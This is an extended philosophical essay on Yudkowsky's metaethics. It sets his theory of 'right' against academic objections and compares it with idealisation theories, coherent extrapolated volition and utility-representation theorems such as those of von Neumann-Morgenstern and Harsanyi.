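The pebblesorters expect all intelligent minds to agree with them. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that no argument, however good, would persuade every possible mind. He considers the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. The count alone proves little, because some claims are true of every mind, such as the claim that no mind both accepts an argument and fails to accept it at the same moment.

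Yudkowsky's second consideration is stronger. Suppose that a machine accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. It is physically possible to build a nearly identical machine with an extra part that sets the output to −3 volts at that moment. The second machine would reject the argument. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind that hears it.

But this is as true of logic as of ethics. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* observes that some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer B from A and "if A, then B". The Tortoise in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll rejects it. Yudkowsky gives a similar example about evidence, in which someone has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, that the next ball will be red. A mind with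 different initial assumptions could obey the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Few people conclude from this that logic is a matter of taste, or that evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

The inference from "this argument cannot persuade her" to "it gives her no reason" therefore needs another premise. The philosopher Bernard Williams supplied one. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she already has. On that view, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to spare anybody. Someone who rejects Williams's view can say that the maximiser has an excellent reason to spare people but is unmoved by it. Arbital does not make this inference either. If only universally persuasive arguments were valid, there would be no valid moral arguments, and Arbital points out that even this conclusion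 would not change what the maximiser does.

The argument also doesn't refute Kant. A Kantian claims only that every fully rational mind would accept certain moral arguments, and the machine with the extra part is obviously defective. Yudkowsky needs a mind that rejects those arguments without being defective. His candidate is the paperclip maximiser, which makes no errors about facts or means. Arbital dismisses the idea that the maximiser might still be unreasonable as "a mere word game". But claiming that some final goals are irrational isn't a word game. Many people would call Parfit's man irrational for not caring about pain on future Tuesdays, and they are not confused about what "irrational" means.

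### Moving the subjectivity

In an online discussion in 2011, the philosopher Richard Chappell interpreted the theory by separating what "right" means from what gives the word that meaning. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like life, happiness and freedom. It has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after suitable idealisation. The desires are not part of the meaning, so "murder is wrong" is a statement about murder and its effects, not about the speaker's psychology.

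Chappell recognises that this is a form of rigidification, so murder would still be wrong even if he had a serial killer's desires. He thinks this improves on the view that "right" simply means "what I want", but raises three objections.

He had made the first of them in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right*. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they disagree. But if Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's function and Sally's to Sally's, both could be speaking truly, and they would not be disagreeing.

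Defenders replied that Bob and Sally probably have the same function. Humans share most of their biology, so whatever in them responds to moral arguments should be much the same in everyone. On this view, Bob and Sally are like two people who get different answers to the same long multiplication, and at least one of them has made an error. *The Meaning of Right* likewise describes people who argue about morality as comparing estimates of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Other defenders accepted that minds that really are different, such as a machine that maximises pencils and one that maximises paperclips, need not disagree about any fact.

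Chappell answered that this accounts only for disagreements that further calculation would resolve. He thinks two people could know every fact, work out every implication of their values and still disagree about abortion. One reader objected that this begs the question. The objection has some merit, since nobody has met two such people, and it is not obvious whether they would be disagreeing about abortion or wanting different things.

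### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the academic form of this objection in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where people use "water" for a liquid other than H2O. Most philosophers agree that a Twin Earthling who says "water is not H2O" does not contradict anyone on Earth.

On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to evaluate acts and decide what to do, and they are normally inclined to do what they call right. In the thought experiment, however, our use of "right" responds to the features of acts that a consequentialist theory describes, while theirs responds to the features that a theory of duties describes. Horgan and Timmons suggest that a difference in temperament could explain this, since people there might feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less. If "right"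 worked like "water", visitors from Earth should conclude that people there were not talking about rightness. Horgan and Timmons expect us to conclude instead that people on the two planets disagree about what is right.

They were arguing against realists who thought moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate their use. The objection applies equally to Yudkowsky, because on his account the twins' minds would pick out a different function. His pebblesorters make the problem easy to overlook. They apply their word "correct" to heaps, so they naturally seem to have a different subject from ours, whereas the twins apply "right" to the same acts as we do and for the same purposes.

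Yudkowsky's defenders can say that we mistake a conflict for a disagreement. The inhabitants of the two planets want incompatible things and might go to war over them, even if all their moral sentences are true. This could explain the intuition, but it is awkward for a cognitivist because it treats the dispute as a clash of attitudes, which is what expressivists think moral disagreement is.

### Doubting one's deepest values

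Chappell's second objection is that the theory makes people implausibly infallible. I may not know what my fundamental values are, but if they determine what "right" refers to, I can know without investigation that they are right. Other participants replied that people can still easily make moral mistakes in practice, because human self-knowledge is poor and working out what one's values imply is hard. Chappell had already granted this. He objects that someone can sensibly wonder whether even her fully extrapolated values would be right, but the theory doesn't leave that question open. One participant more sympathetic to the theory admitted that he did wonder about this, and thought that allowing for it would require a considerable retreat from Yudkowsky's position.

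Rigidification addresses whether murder would be right if I had different values, but it does not help if my actual values, correctly extrapolated, turn out to approve of murder. I cannot appeal to my actual values to reject that supposition, because it is about what those values are. On Yudkowsky's theory, I would have to conclude that murder had been right all along. A defender can say that we know enough about ourselves to dismiss the possibility, just as we know that morality isn't about paperclips. But many people would say that such a discovery showed something terrible about them and gave them no reason to think murder was right.

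Another participant asked whether Chappell would be content with a powerful machine that correctly followed his values. The participant argued that, if so, the theory is good enough for designing such a machine, whatever its other faults. The theory may be good enough for that and still be wrong about what "right" means.

### Heat and the tooth fairy

The third objection is that preferences should not help determine what "right" refers to. Chappell thinks that moral judgements aim at a standard outside ourselves. The reply in the discussion was that no such standard is available, and that information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as humans and is missing from many possible minds. Chappell answered that if this is so, the proper conclusion is error theory. He suggested that saying morality exists "as a computation" is like saying the tooth fairy exists "as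 one's mother".

Arbital instead compares morality to heat. Physicists found that heat is the disordered motion of particles rather than a basic ingredient of the world, and nobody concluded from this that fires are not warm. Whether morality is more like heat or more like the tooth fairy depends on how many of our beliefs about it remain true after this kind of reduction, and on how central the others were. Yudkowsky keeps the beliefs that people can be wrong about morality and that changing their minds would not change it. He gives up the belief that a valid moral argument ought to move anyone who understands it. Chappell does not need that belief either, since he agrees that many minds would never be moved. He objects that Yudkowsky's account lacks a standard by which those minds would be wrong in their own terms as well as in ours.

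Chappell also has to explain what connects the word "right" with that external standard. Matti Eklund argues that realists who think reality itself favours certain ways of acting must say that the word's role in guiding action fixes its reference. The inhabitants of Earth and Moral Twin Earth would then refer to the same property, despite their different temperaments, because the word plays the same role for both. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that this account of reference is false. If both Eklund and the Schroeters are right, realists of this kind have a problem at least as serious as Yudkowsky's.

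### Moral functionalism

Arbital lists several similar academic theories, and Yudkowsky has said that the closest he found was the moral functionalism of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. They start from folk morality, the network of largely unspoken principles people use to make and argue about moral judgements. Some connect moral words with ordinary descriptions, some connect moral words with each other, and some connect moral judgement with motivation.

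Jackson defines moral words by replacing them with variables in a statement of folk morality. A very short version might be: "There are properties R and F such that acts with F usually have R, dividing a pie equally among people with equal claims usually has F, and people usually want to perform acts that they believe to have R." The only moral word left is "claims", which a longer version would also have to replace. Rightness is whatever property fills the role of R, and fairness is whatever property fills the role of F. Because present folk morality contains confusions, Jackson uses the mature version that people would reach after much debate and critical reflection.

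Like Yudkowsky, Jackson and Pettit think that a large structure, which no speaker could write out in full, gives moral words their meaning, and that reflection would improve it. But they begin with a public practice, whereas he begins with one person's mind at one moment. Their version better explains how Bob and Sally can disagree, because both take part in the same practice. It has no such advantage on Moral Twin Earth, where the practice is different, and Horgan and Timmons later used their thought experiment against Jackson. Jackson and Pettit also build a link with motivation into the meaning of moral words, while Yudkowsky's function contains nothing about whether the beings who understand it will care.

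### The open question

Anyone who identifies goodness with a natural property has to answer an argument from Moore's *Principia Ethica*. Moore thought that if "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But someone who understands both words can still wonder whether pleasant things are good. Moore believed the same was true of every natural property, so he concluded that goodness is not one.

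Arbital replies that the identity between goodness and extrapolated volition need not be obvious, and that someone might have to consider many arguments before she saw it. For example, if a philosopher told the pebblesorters that a heap is correct when nobody can divide it into equal smaller heaps of more than one pebble, she would be describing exactly the standard they had always used. But because they have never managed to put that standard into words, they could understand her and still wonder whether she was right. An open question may therefore show only that people do not fully understand their own concepts.

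In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky adds that if we could write out in full both "right" and the function that a human brain computes, we would get the same enormous sentence twice. Asking why happiness is good is then like asking why 4 = 4, while asking whether a particular act is right is like asking why 2 + 2 = 4. This assumes that the person asking and the person answering have the same function, which they do not in Moral Twin Earth. It also assumes that the question would be settled once we had the full sentence. Chappell thinks it would stay open even for someone who had made no error and overlooked nothing. The pebblesorter example cannot help decide this, because Yudkowsky stipulated the pebblesorters' standard.

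### Why readers classify the theory differently

In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, the blogger ChrisHallquist (2013) asked why so many people had found Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics unclear. Readers in the discussion that followed disagreed about what to call his position. Arbital presents the theory as a rescue of moral realism, and Yudkowsky calls his view "real and objective, just not universal". Others call it subjectivism or relativism, and each of these labels, including realism, fits the theory's answer to a different question.

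| Question | Answer on Yudkowsky's theory | Label this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Can a moral judgement be true, and can everyone be wrong about it? | Yes | Realism |
| Would murder become right if we came to approve of it? | No | Realism |
| Do a speaker's attitudes fix what "right" refers to? | Yes | Subjectivism |
| Could another species truly apply its word for "right" to different acts? | Yes | Relativism |

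One participant in ChrisHallquist's discussion pointed out that being subjective is different from being relative. If morality were whatever the local law required, it would vary from country to country without depending on what any individual felt. If it depended on attitudes that all humans shared, it would be subjective but the same for all of us. Another participant traced the confusion to the word "good", which some people use for one fixed standard and others use for whatever standard an agent happens to have. People using the first sense would say that a paperclip maximiser does not care about the good, while people using the second would say that it thinks paperclips are good.

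Moral realism is usually defined as the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Whether Yudkowsky is a realist depends on what "independently" means. He is one if it means that the claims would stay true if attitudes changed, but not if it means that attitudes have no role in determining which property the claims are about. How relativist he is depends on how much human minds have in common. If extrapolating every human mind would yield the same function, verdicts would be relative only between humans and beings like the pebblesorters. Otherwise, two people could give opposite verdicts on the same act and both be right.

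## Whether reflection would lead people to the same values

On Yudkowsky's theory, whether two people who disagree about abortion can both be right depends on what each would value after reflection. The same question arises for many academic theories, because they also define value by what someone would want or approve of under better conditions than ours. Such idealisation might produce a different result for each person, the same result for all humans, the same result for every intelligent being, or no result.

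### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines those facts vividly, has no personal stake or favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth considered his theory a form of absolutism, because all speakers refer to the same observer. But the description doesn't guarantee that two such observers would react alike, and a "normal" observer is presumably a normal human. An ideal observer from a species of intelligent predators might approve of very different acts.

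Peter Railton's theory defines what is good for a particular person by what her own adviser, a fully informed version of herself, would want for her. As Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The adviser considers what would suit the actual person, so my informed self would want me to carry a map even though it has no use for one itself.

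The full-information requirement deals with obvious errors, such as wanting to drink a glass of petrol that one takes for gin. Full-information theories also tie a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that without this link it would be hard to say why she should take an interest in her own good.

### Wei Dai's six alternatives

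*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), by the cryptographer Wei Dai, lists six possibilities he finds plausible. He asks what one should value and sets aside the meaning of moral words. The table's first two columns summarise his list and the academic labels he suggests, and the last two give the consequences for the claims about human-dependence and optimisation.

| Alternative | Label | Whose values? | Anything definite to optimise? |
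|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what to prefer, and most intelligent beings discover and follow them | Realist and internalist | Universal | Yes |
| 2. There are facts about what everyone should value, but they move only part of each mind | Realist and externalist | Universal moral values, mixed with idiosyncratic ones | Yes, a compromise for each agent |
| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn drives and intuitions into preferences | Relativist | Personal | Yes, one correct result for each starting point |
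| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection converges | Subjectivist | Personal | Yes, whatever the person settles on |
| 5. Reflection diverges, perhaps depending on whether you had coffee first | Moral anti-realist | Only those of agents that are already rational | Not for humans |
| 6. There are no normative facts, even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | Nobody's in particular | No |

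The third and fourth alternatives both give each person her own values, but only the third allows for mistakes in how she reflects on them. Wei Dai explains in the comments that, on the third, a person could reflect until her views were stable and still end up with the wrong values for her because she had reflected wrongly.

None of the six possibilities makes value specifically human. One commenter proposed adding another, that no facts bind all intelligent beings but humans would mostly agree once they were consistent. Wei Dai replied that this was only a subdivision of the fourth and fifth. If he is right, values are human only in the sense that people start with similar values and still have similar values after reflection. That would be a psychological fact, and it could be true of most people but not all.

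Wei Dai thought that "3 or maybe 4" on his list came closest to Yudkowsky's view. He was unsure because he did not know whether Yudkowsky believed in facts about how to turn drives into preferences that are relevant to every agent, not just to humans. In a reply, a commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky accepts "3-4" on Wei Dai's terminology but disputes the terminology. The commenter rejects the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind, and denies that moral realism requires one. Wei Dai reserves "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and be at least somewhat moved by, so a theory that Arbital presents as realist is relativist on his list.

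### Knowing what every life is like

Wei Dai's fifth alternative is a serious possibility partly because it is unclear what a fully informed person would be. Full-information theories require a person to grasp the lives open to her imaginatively as well as intellectually, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common idea that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. But some lives may be impossible to appreciate together.

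Someone who has never heard of cities may live contentedly on a remote farm. To know what that life is like from the inside, the adviser would have to be ignorant of the alternatives, but to compare it with them she has to know about them. A devout life may also feel as it does only to a believer, and the adviser cannot be a believer and an atheist at the same time. She could live the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Erasing her memory between lives would prevent that, but she would still need to recover all the memories at the end and compare the lives from a single point of view.

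Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel argues that people value things as they do largely because of the limitations that idealisation removes. Someone with only one life and little time may care about finishing a book in a way that an adviser with unlimited time cannot.

How the adviser receives her information also matters. Richard Brandt defined a good thing as one that a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes this as repeatedly and vividly representing to oneself all the available information that could affect one's desires. Velleman objects that a fact can be represented in more than one way. A table of deaths in a famine and a film of the same deaths may affect a viewer's desires very differently. Brandt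 wanted the process to be free of value judgements, but someone has to decide whether to use the table or the film.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority over the person she advises. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's complaint that the theory identifies a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that the person's ideals are among her motives. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the adviser to decide how much weight those ideals should get against her other wants. Shemmer adds that my informed self may know I would love glass-blowing, but she cannot sensibly want me to want it if she has no reliable way of giving me a reason to.

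These objections are strongest against the claim that full information would let a person rank every possible life, and much weaker against ordinary uses of the idea. For example, the person holding the glass of petrol does not need to have lived every possible life to know that she would rather not drink it.

### Two arguments in two orders

Even if an adviser could take in everything, the order in which she took it in might matter. Suppose a student has not decided whether to trust simple moral principles or her reactions to particular cases. One argument for trusting principles is that simple theories in science have often corrected common sense. An argument for trusting her reactions uses the case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Under the principle "save as many lives as possible", the surgeon should kill the patient, which the student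 finds horrifying.

Suppose her trust in principles starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The argument from science raises it by 20, unless it is already below 50, in which case she answers that ethics is not like science. The surgeon case lowers it by 20, unless it is already above 50, in which case she dismisses her horror as a bias.

| Order | At the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
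| Science, then surgeon | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Surgeon, then science | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The student hears the same arguments either way, but their order determines whether she sides with the surgeon or condemns him. Going over the arguments again only strengthens the view she has already formed.

Order makes no difference to an ideal reasoner weighing evidence about a matter of fact. If one piece of evidence triples the odds of a hypothesis and another halves them, even odds become 3 to 2 whichever comes first. The student's case is different because each argument changes the standard by which she judges the next. A realist can say that at most one of the two orders led her to the truth. But if value is whatever she would endorse after reflection, she has two answers and nothing independent to check them against. She could see where both orders lead before choosing between them, but she would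 need a standard to choose by, and the two orders lead to different standards.

I made up how this student reasons, so the example shows only that such divergence is possible. Nobody has seen anyone complete an ideal process of reflection, let alone do so twice in different orders.

### Choosing the idealisation

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith argues that choosing an idealisation process already involves value judgements. He is criticising "idealizing subjectivism", a view he had leaned towards himself. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" excludes realists who think that reflection helps people detect a value that exists regardless.

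Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in intricate patterns, for reasons the present Carlsmith cannot understand. Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer to whether the result would be conscious is no. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe warns would be a terrible mistake to choose. He may have seen something precious or become as alien as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith can't settle this by asking which of them has the correct values, because on this view galaxy Joe's attitudes determine which values are correct.

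More ordinary cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. Where there is an independent truth, we can judge a method by whether it finds that truth, but an idealising subjectivist has no independent truth about value to appeal to.

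Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes, such as giving her full information. But if facts alone cannot settle what she should want for its own sake, as Hume's followers believe, then more facts will not resolve her conflicts. She would still have to decide, for example, how to weigh simple principles against common sense.

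Another option is to use the procedure the person actually favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and it is unclear why her views about procedures should overrule her other values. If her favoured procedure would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably reject the procedure.

The remaining option is to use the procedure her idealised self would favour, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Requiring that a person approve of the procedure after going through it rules out few procedures, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

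### When partial agreement is enough

The best reply is that reflection can settle some questions without having exactly one result. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person needs to not be bald. Similarly, few of his possible idealised selves seem likely to want to eat as many bricks as possible. If every plausible version of him would reject torturing cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagree about much else.

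This reply preserves the idea that people can be wrong about their values, but it may leave them with only a partial ranking of futures, rather than a single quantity to maximise. Suppose a person's reflection has two possible endpoints. Three futures score 100, 70 and 10 at one endpoint, and 0, 70 and 10 at the other. The second future scores higher than the third at both endpoints, so she has good reason to prefer it. But the first is best at one endpoint and worst at the other, so choosing between it and the second would require weights for the endpoints, which her reflection has not given her.

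A partial ranking is enough for many decisions, because it can rule out disasters and identify changes that are improvements by every endpoint's standards. It is less helpful for optimising the whole future, because if value is fragile, the best future by one endpoint's standards could be nearly worthless by another's.

A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests treating idealisation as a useful heuristic instead of a definition of the good. A person could improve her situation in small steps, perhaps first removing the threat of some catastrophe, and let each improved version of herself choose the next step. The commenter admits that even these steps involve value judgements. Carlsmith goes further and treats his hypothetical selves as advisers whom he may ignore. If he learned that his idealised self would be a villain, he could reject both that self and the procedure that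 produced it. An idealising subjectivist would find this hard to accept, because the verdict of idealisation was supposed to be final, unlike ordinary advice. The view also implies that a perfectly coherent lover of suffering, like Sharon Street's imaginary Caligula, need not be making a mistake.

### Combining the wishes of many people

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to deal with divergence between people, rather than within one person's reflection. This is a plan for what a very powerful AI should do first, not a definition of "right". The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

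Yudkowsky describes three ways that extrapolating a person's wishes can become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as when a person might come to want either of two things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand may be no reason to fill people's lives with it,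 but is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Before finishing the paper, he decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace those instructions with better ones.

If people's wishes do not cohere, the AI must not force them to. Humanity may not want anything in this sense, in which case Yudkowsky says the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He would allow the programmers to try a few other plausible definitions of what humanity wants, but not to search through many until they found a result they liked. He also does not mind if several satisfactory starting points would lead to different final procedures, as long as people would be happy living with the result.

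He gives some reasons to expect agreement. People who know more will stop disagreeing about facts, and some hatreds will fade as people become more like who they wish to be. Other hatreds may cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi's love for everyone adds to Martin Luther King's. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual and about equally strong. If 90% of people despised the same 10%, their hatred would add up just as love does.

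Yudkowsky acknowledges that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish on reflection and 20% kind, the majority might vote to exclude the minority, or to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to prevent this in advance by having programmers write their own list of inalienable rights into the AI, because he thinks they would be taking over the world and would probably get some of the rights wrong. He considers a different safeguard, a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but not change the result. In his view, even a coherent result would have no moral authority, and people who disagreed with it would not be obliged to change their minds.

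### Whether societies would aim at the good

A society could aim at the good without such a machine if enough people came to recognise and care about it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. Much of today's agreement may exist because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final values directly, differences between those values could matter much more.

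They are more hopeful about compromise. If only some people come to care about what is really good, they could still trade with everyone else. For example, a group that cares mostly about Earth could keep it and let another group use distant galaxies, and both could get most of what they want. This works only if nobody has enough power to ignore the others, and if groups don't win concessions by threatening to create what others most dread. Trade also achieves less when groups want the same resources. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with something different, and value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, an equal split gives each only half of what it wants.

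Wei Dai still regards the underlying metaethical questions as unsolved. He thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his answers. He also thinks it is a bad plan for anyone to try to solve such problems under a deadline and build the solution into an AI, especially while most professional philosophers reject that solution. Coherent extrapolated volition partly addresses this concern, because it would let humanity's extrapolated wishes replace the programmers' theory with a better one. But the programmers would still have to choose whose minds to extrapolate and how to begin, and Yudkowsky accepts that those choices could greatly change the outcome.

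## When a morality can be written as maximising something

If someone's ranking of futures still leaves some pairs unranked after she has reflected, she has no single quantity to maximise. But even if morality ranked every option, the claim that it maximises something could mean three things.

- Representation: there is some quantity such that an act is right exactly when no available alternative would produce more of it.
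- Explanation: right acts are right because they produce the most of that quantity.
- Deliberation: people should decide what to do by calculating that quantity.

Suppose the right acts are always the ones that produce the most happiness, and that visiting a friend in hospital is one of them. Happiness then represents morality, but it may not explain why the visit is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a view, associated with the clergyman William Paley, on which the visit is right because God wills it, and God wills whatever produces the most happiness. A utilitarian thinks happiness does explain why the visit is right, but she can still advise you not to calculate. Estimating total happiness at the bedside makes a visitor poor company, and doing it beforehand might lead him not to go. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, compares this to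 falling asleep, which people often do less well when they aim at it.

### What a utility function requires

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a ranking amounts to maximising a quantity. They considered rankings of prospects, which give each possible outcome a probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, which for any prospects A, B and C come to this:

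- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

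If a ranking satisfies these axioms, and treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles according to the overall probabilities of its final outcomes, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a prospect p is Σp(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability that p gives to outcome x.

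Suppose a rescue team might save ten miners, four or none. We can give saving all ten a utility of 1 and saving none a utility of 0. If a moral code ranks saving four for certain as equal to a 60% chance of saving all ten, saving four has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss between saving four and saving none has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the code must rank it as equal to a 30% chance of saving all ten.

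The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, changes nothing. It therefore makes no sense to say that one outcome has three times the utility of another. Differences in utility can be compared this way, so the step from saving none to saving four can be one and a half times the step from saving four to saving ten.

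The theorem is about representing the code's ranking, not explaining it. Saving four has a utility of 0.6 because of where the code ranks it.

The axioms also place no limit on how complicated u can be. Any table of numbers, even one with billions of unrelated entries, generates a ranking of prospects that satisfies all four axioms. A morality could therefore maximise Yudkowsky's enormous function just as easily as Sidgwick's surplus of pleasure. Nor does a simple rule always give a morality something to maximise. The rules of rock, paper, scissors take one sentence to state, but no scoring of the three moves makes the higher score win every time.

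### Cycles and redescription

If A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, no utility function can represent the ranking, because the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

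Maurice's preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both choices. He could say the outcomes differ, because staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. A utility function could then score the four outcomes, with 3 for staying at home instead of visiting Rome, 2 for visiting Rome, 1 for mountaineering, and 0 for staying at home instead of mountaineering.

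This method is too permissive because it works for anything. We can describe every option so that it includes the alternatives available at the time, assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and conclude that the agent maximises utility. A man who makes all his decisions by rolling dice would pass this test, and so would a falling stone, if falling scores 1 and hovering scores 0. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses Broome's warning that redescription can leave requirements such as transitivity with no content.

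Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's redescription is legitimate because he may reasonably care about cowardice, but it would not be if the only difference he could cite were that one choice took place on a Tuesday. This gives transitivity some content again, but we have to decide which differences matter before we can tell whether a ranking contains a cycle, and in ethics that decision is itself a moral judgement.

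### Harsanyi's theorem

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows a moral utility function to depend on anything at all. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that it must be a sum of the utilities of individual people. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, Mill and Sidgwick had argued for utilitarianism but taken the adding for granted. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk interpret it, has three main premises:

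- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the four axioms.
- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is known as the Pareto principle.)

For a fixed population, overall goodness is then a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each u is one person's utility function and each weight is positive. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls this result "weighted utilitarian". Making the weights equal requires a further premise of impartiality and some way to compare one person's utility with another's.

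Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about sharing fruit to show where the addition comes from. A simpler version involves two ways of tossing a coin to decide whether Ann and Bob receive a medicine.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both receive it | Neither receives it |
| Separately | Only Ann receives it | Only Bob receives it |

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of getting the medicine in both prospects. If each person's good depends only on whether that person gets the medicine, the two prospects are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Let V be overall utility, with V(neither) = 0. Then ½V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob), so V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob).

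Tossing for both together guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal, while tossing separately guarantees that one of them goes without. An egalitarian may already be uneasy that this difference cannot matter under the premises.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. Suppose there is one kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so both outcomes have the same utility, v. Tossing a coin has an expected utility of ½v + ½v = v, so it is no better than giving the kidney to Ann. But most people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance. If they are right, the overall ranking violates the axioms that Harsanyi applied to it.

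Broome answers by including fairness in the outcomes. If Bob loses a toss, he has had his chance, but if a doctor passes him over, he is treated unfairly. Suppose this unfairness lowers the utility of giving Ann the kidney outright from v to v − f. The toss is then better by f, and preferring it violates no axiom. This redescription passes Broome's own test, since it is rational to mind being treated unfairly.

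But it causes a problem elsewhere in the argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof depends on an assumption he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. They find this harmless, because ethical theory can consider cases that are merely logically possible. But it is logically impossible for Bob's outcome to be "losing a fair toss" while Ann's is "receiving the kidney without a toss". A version of the theorem holds without the assumption, but it no longer determines a unique set of weights.

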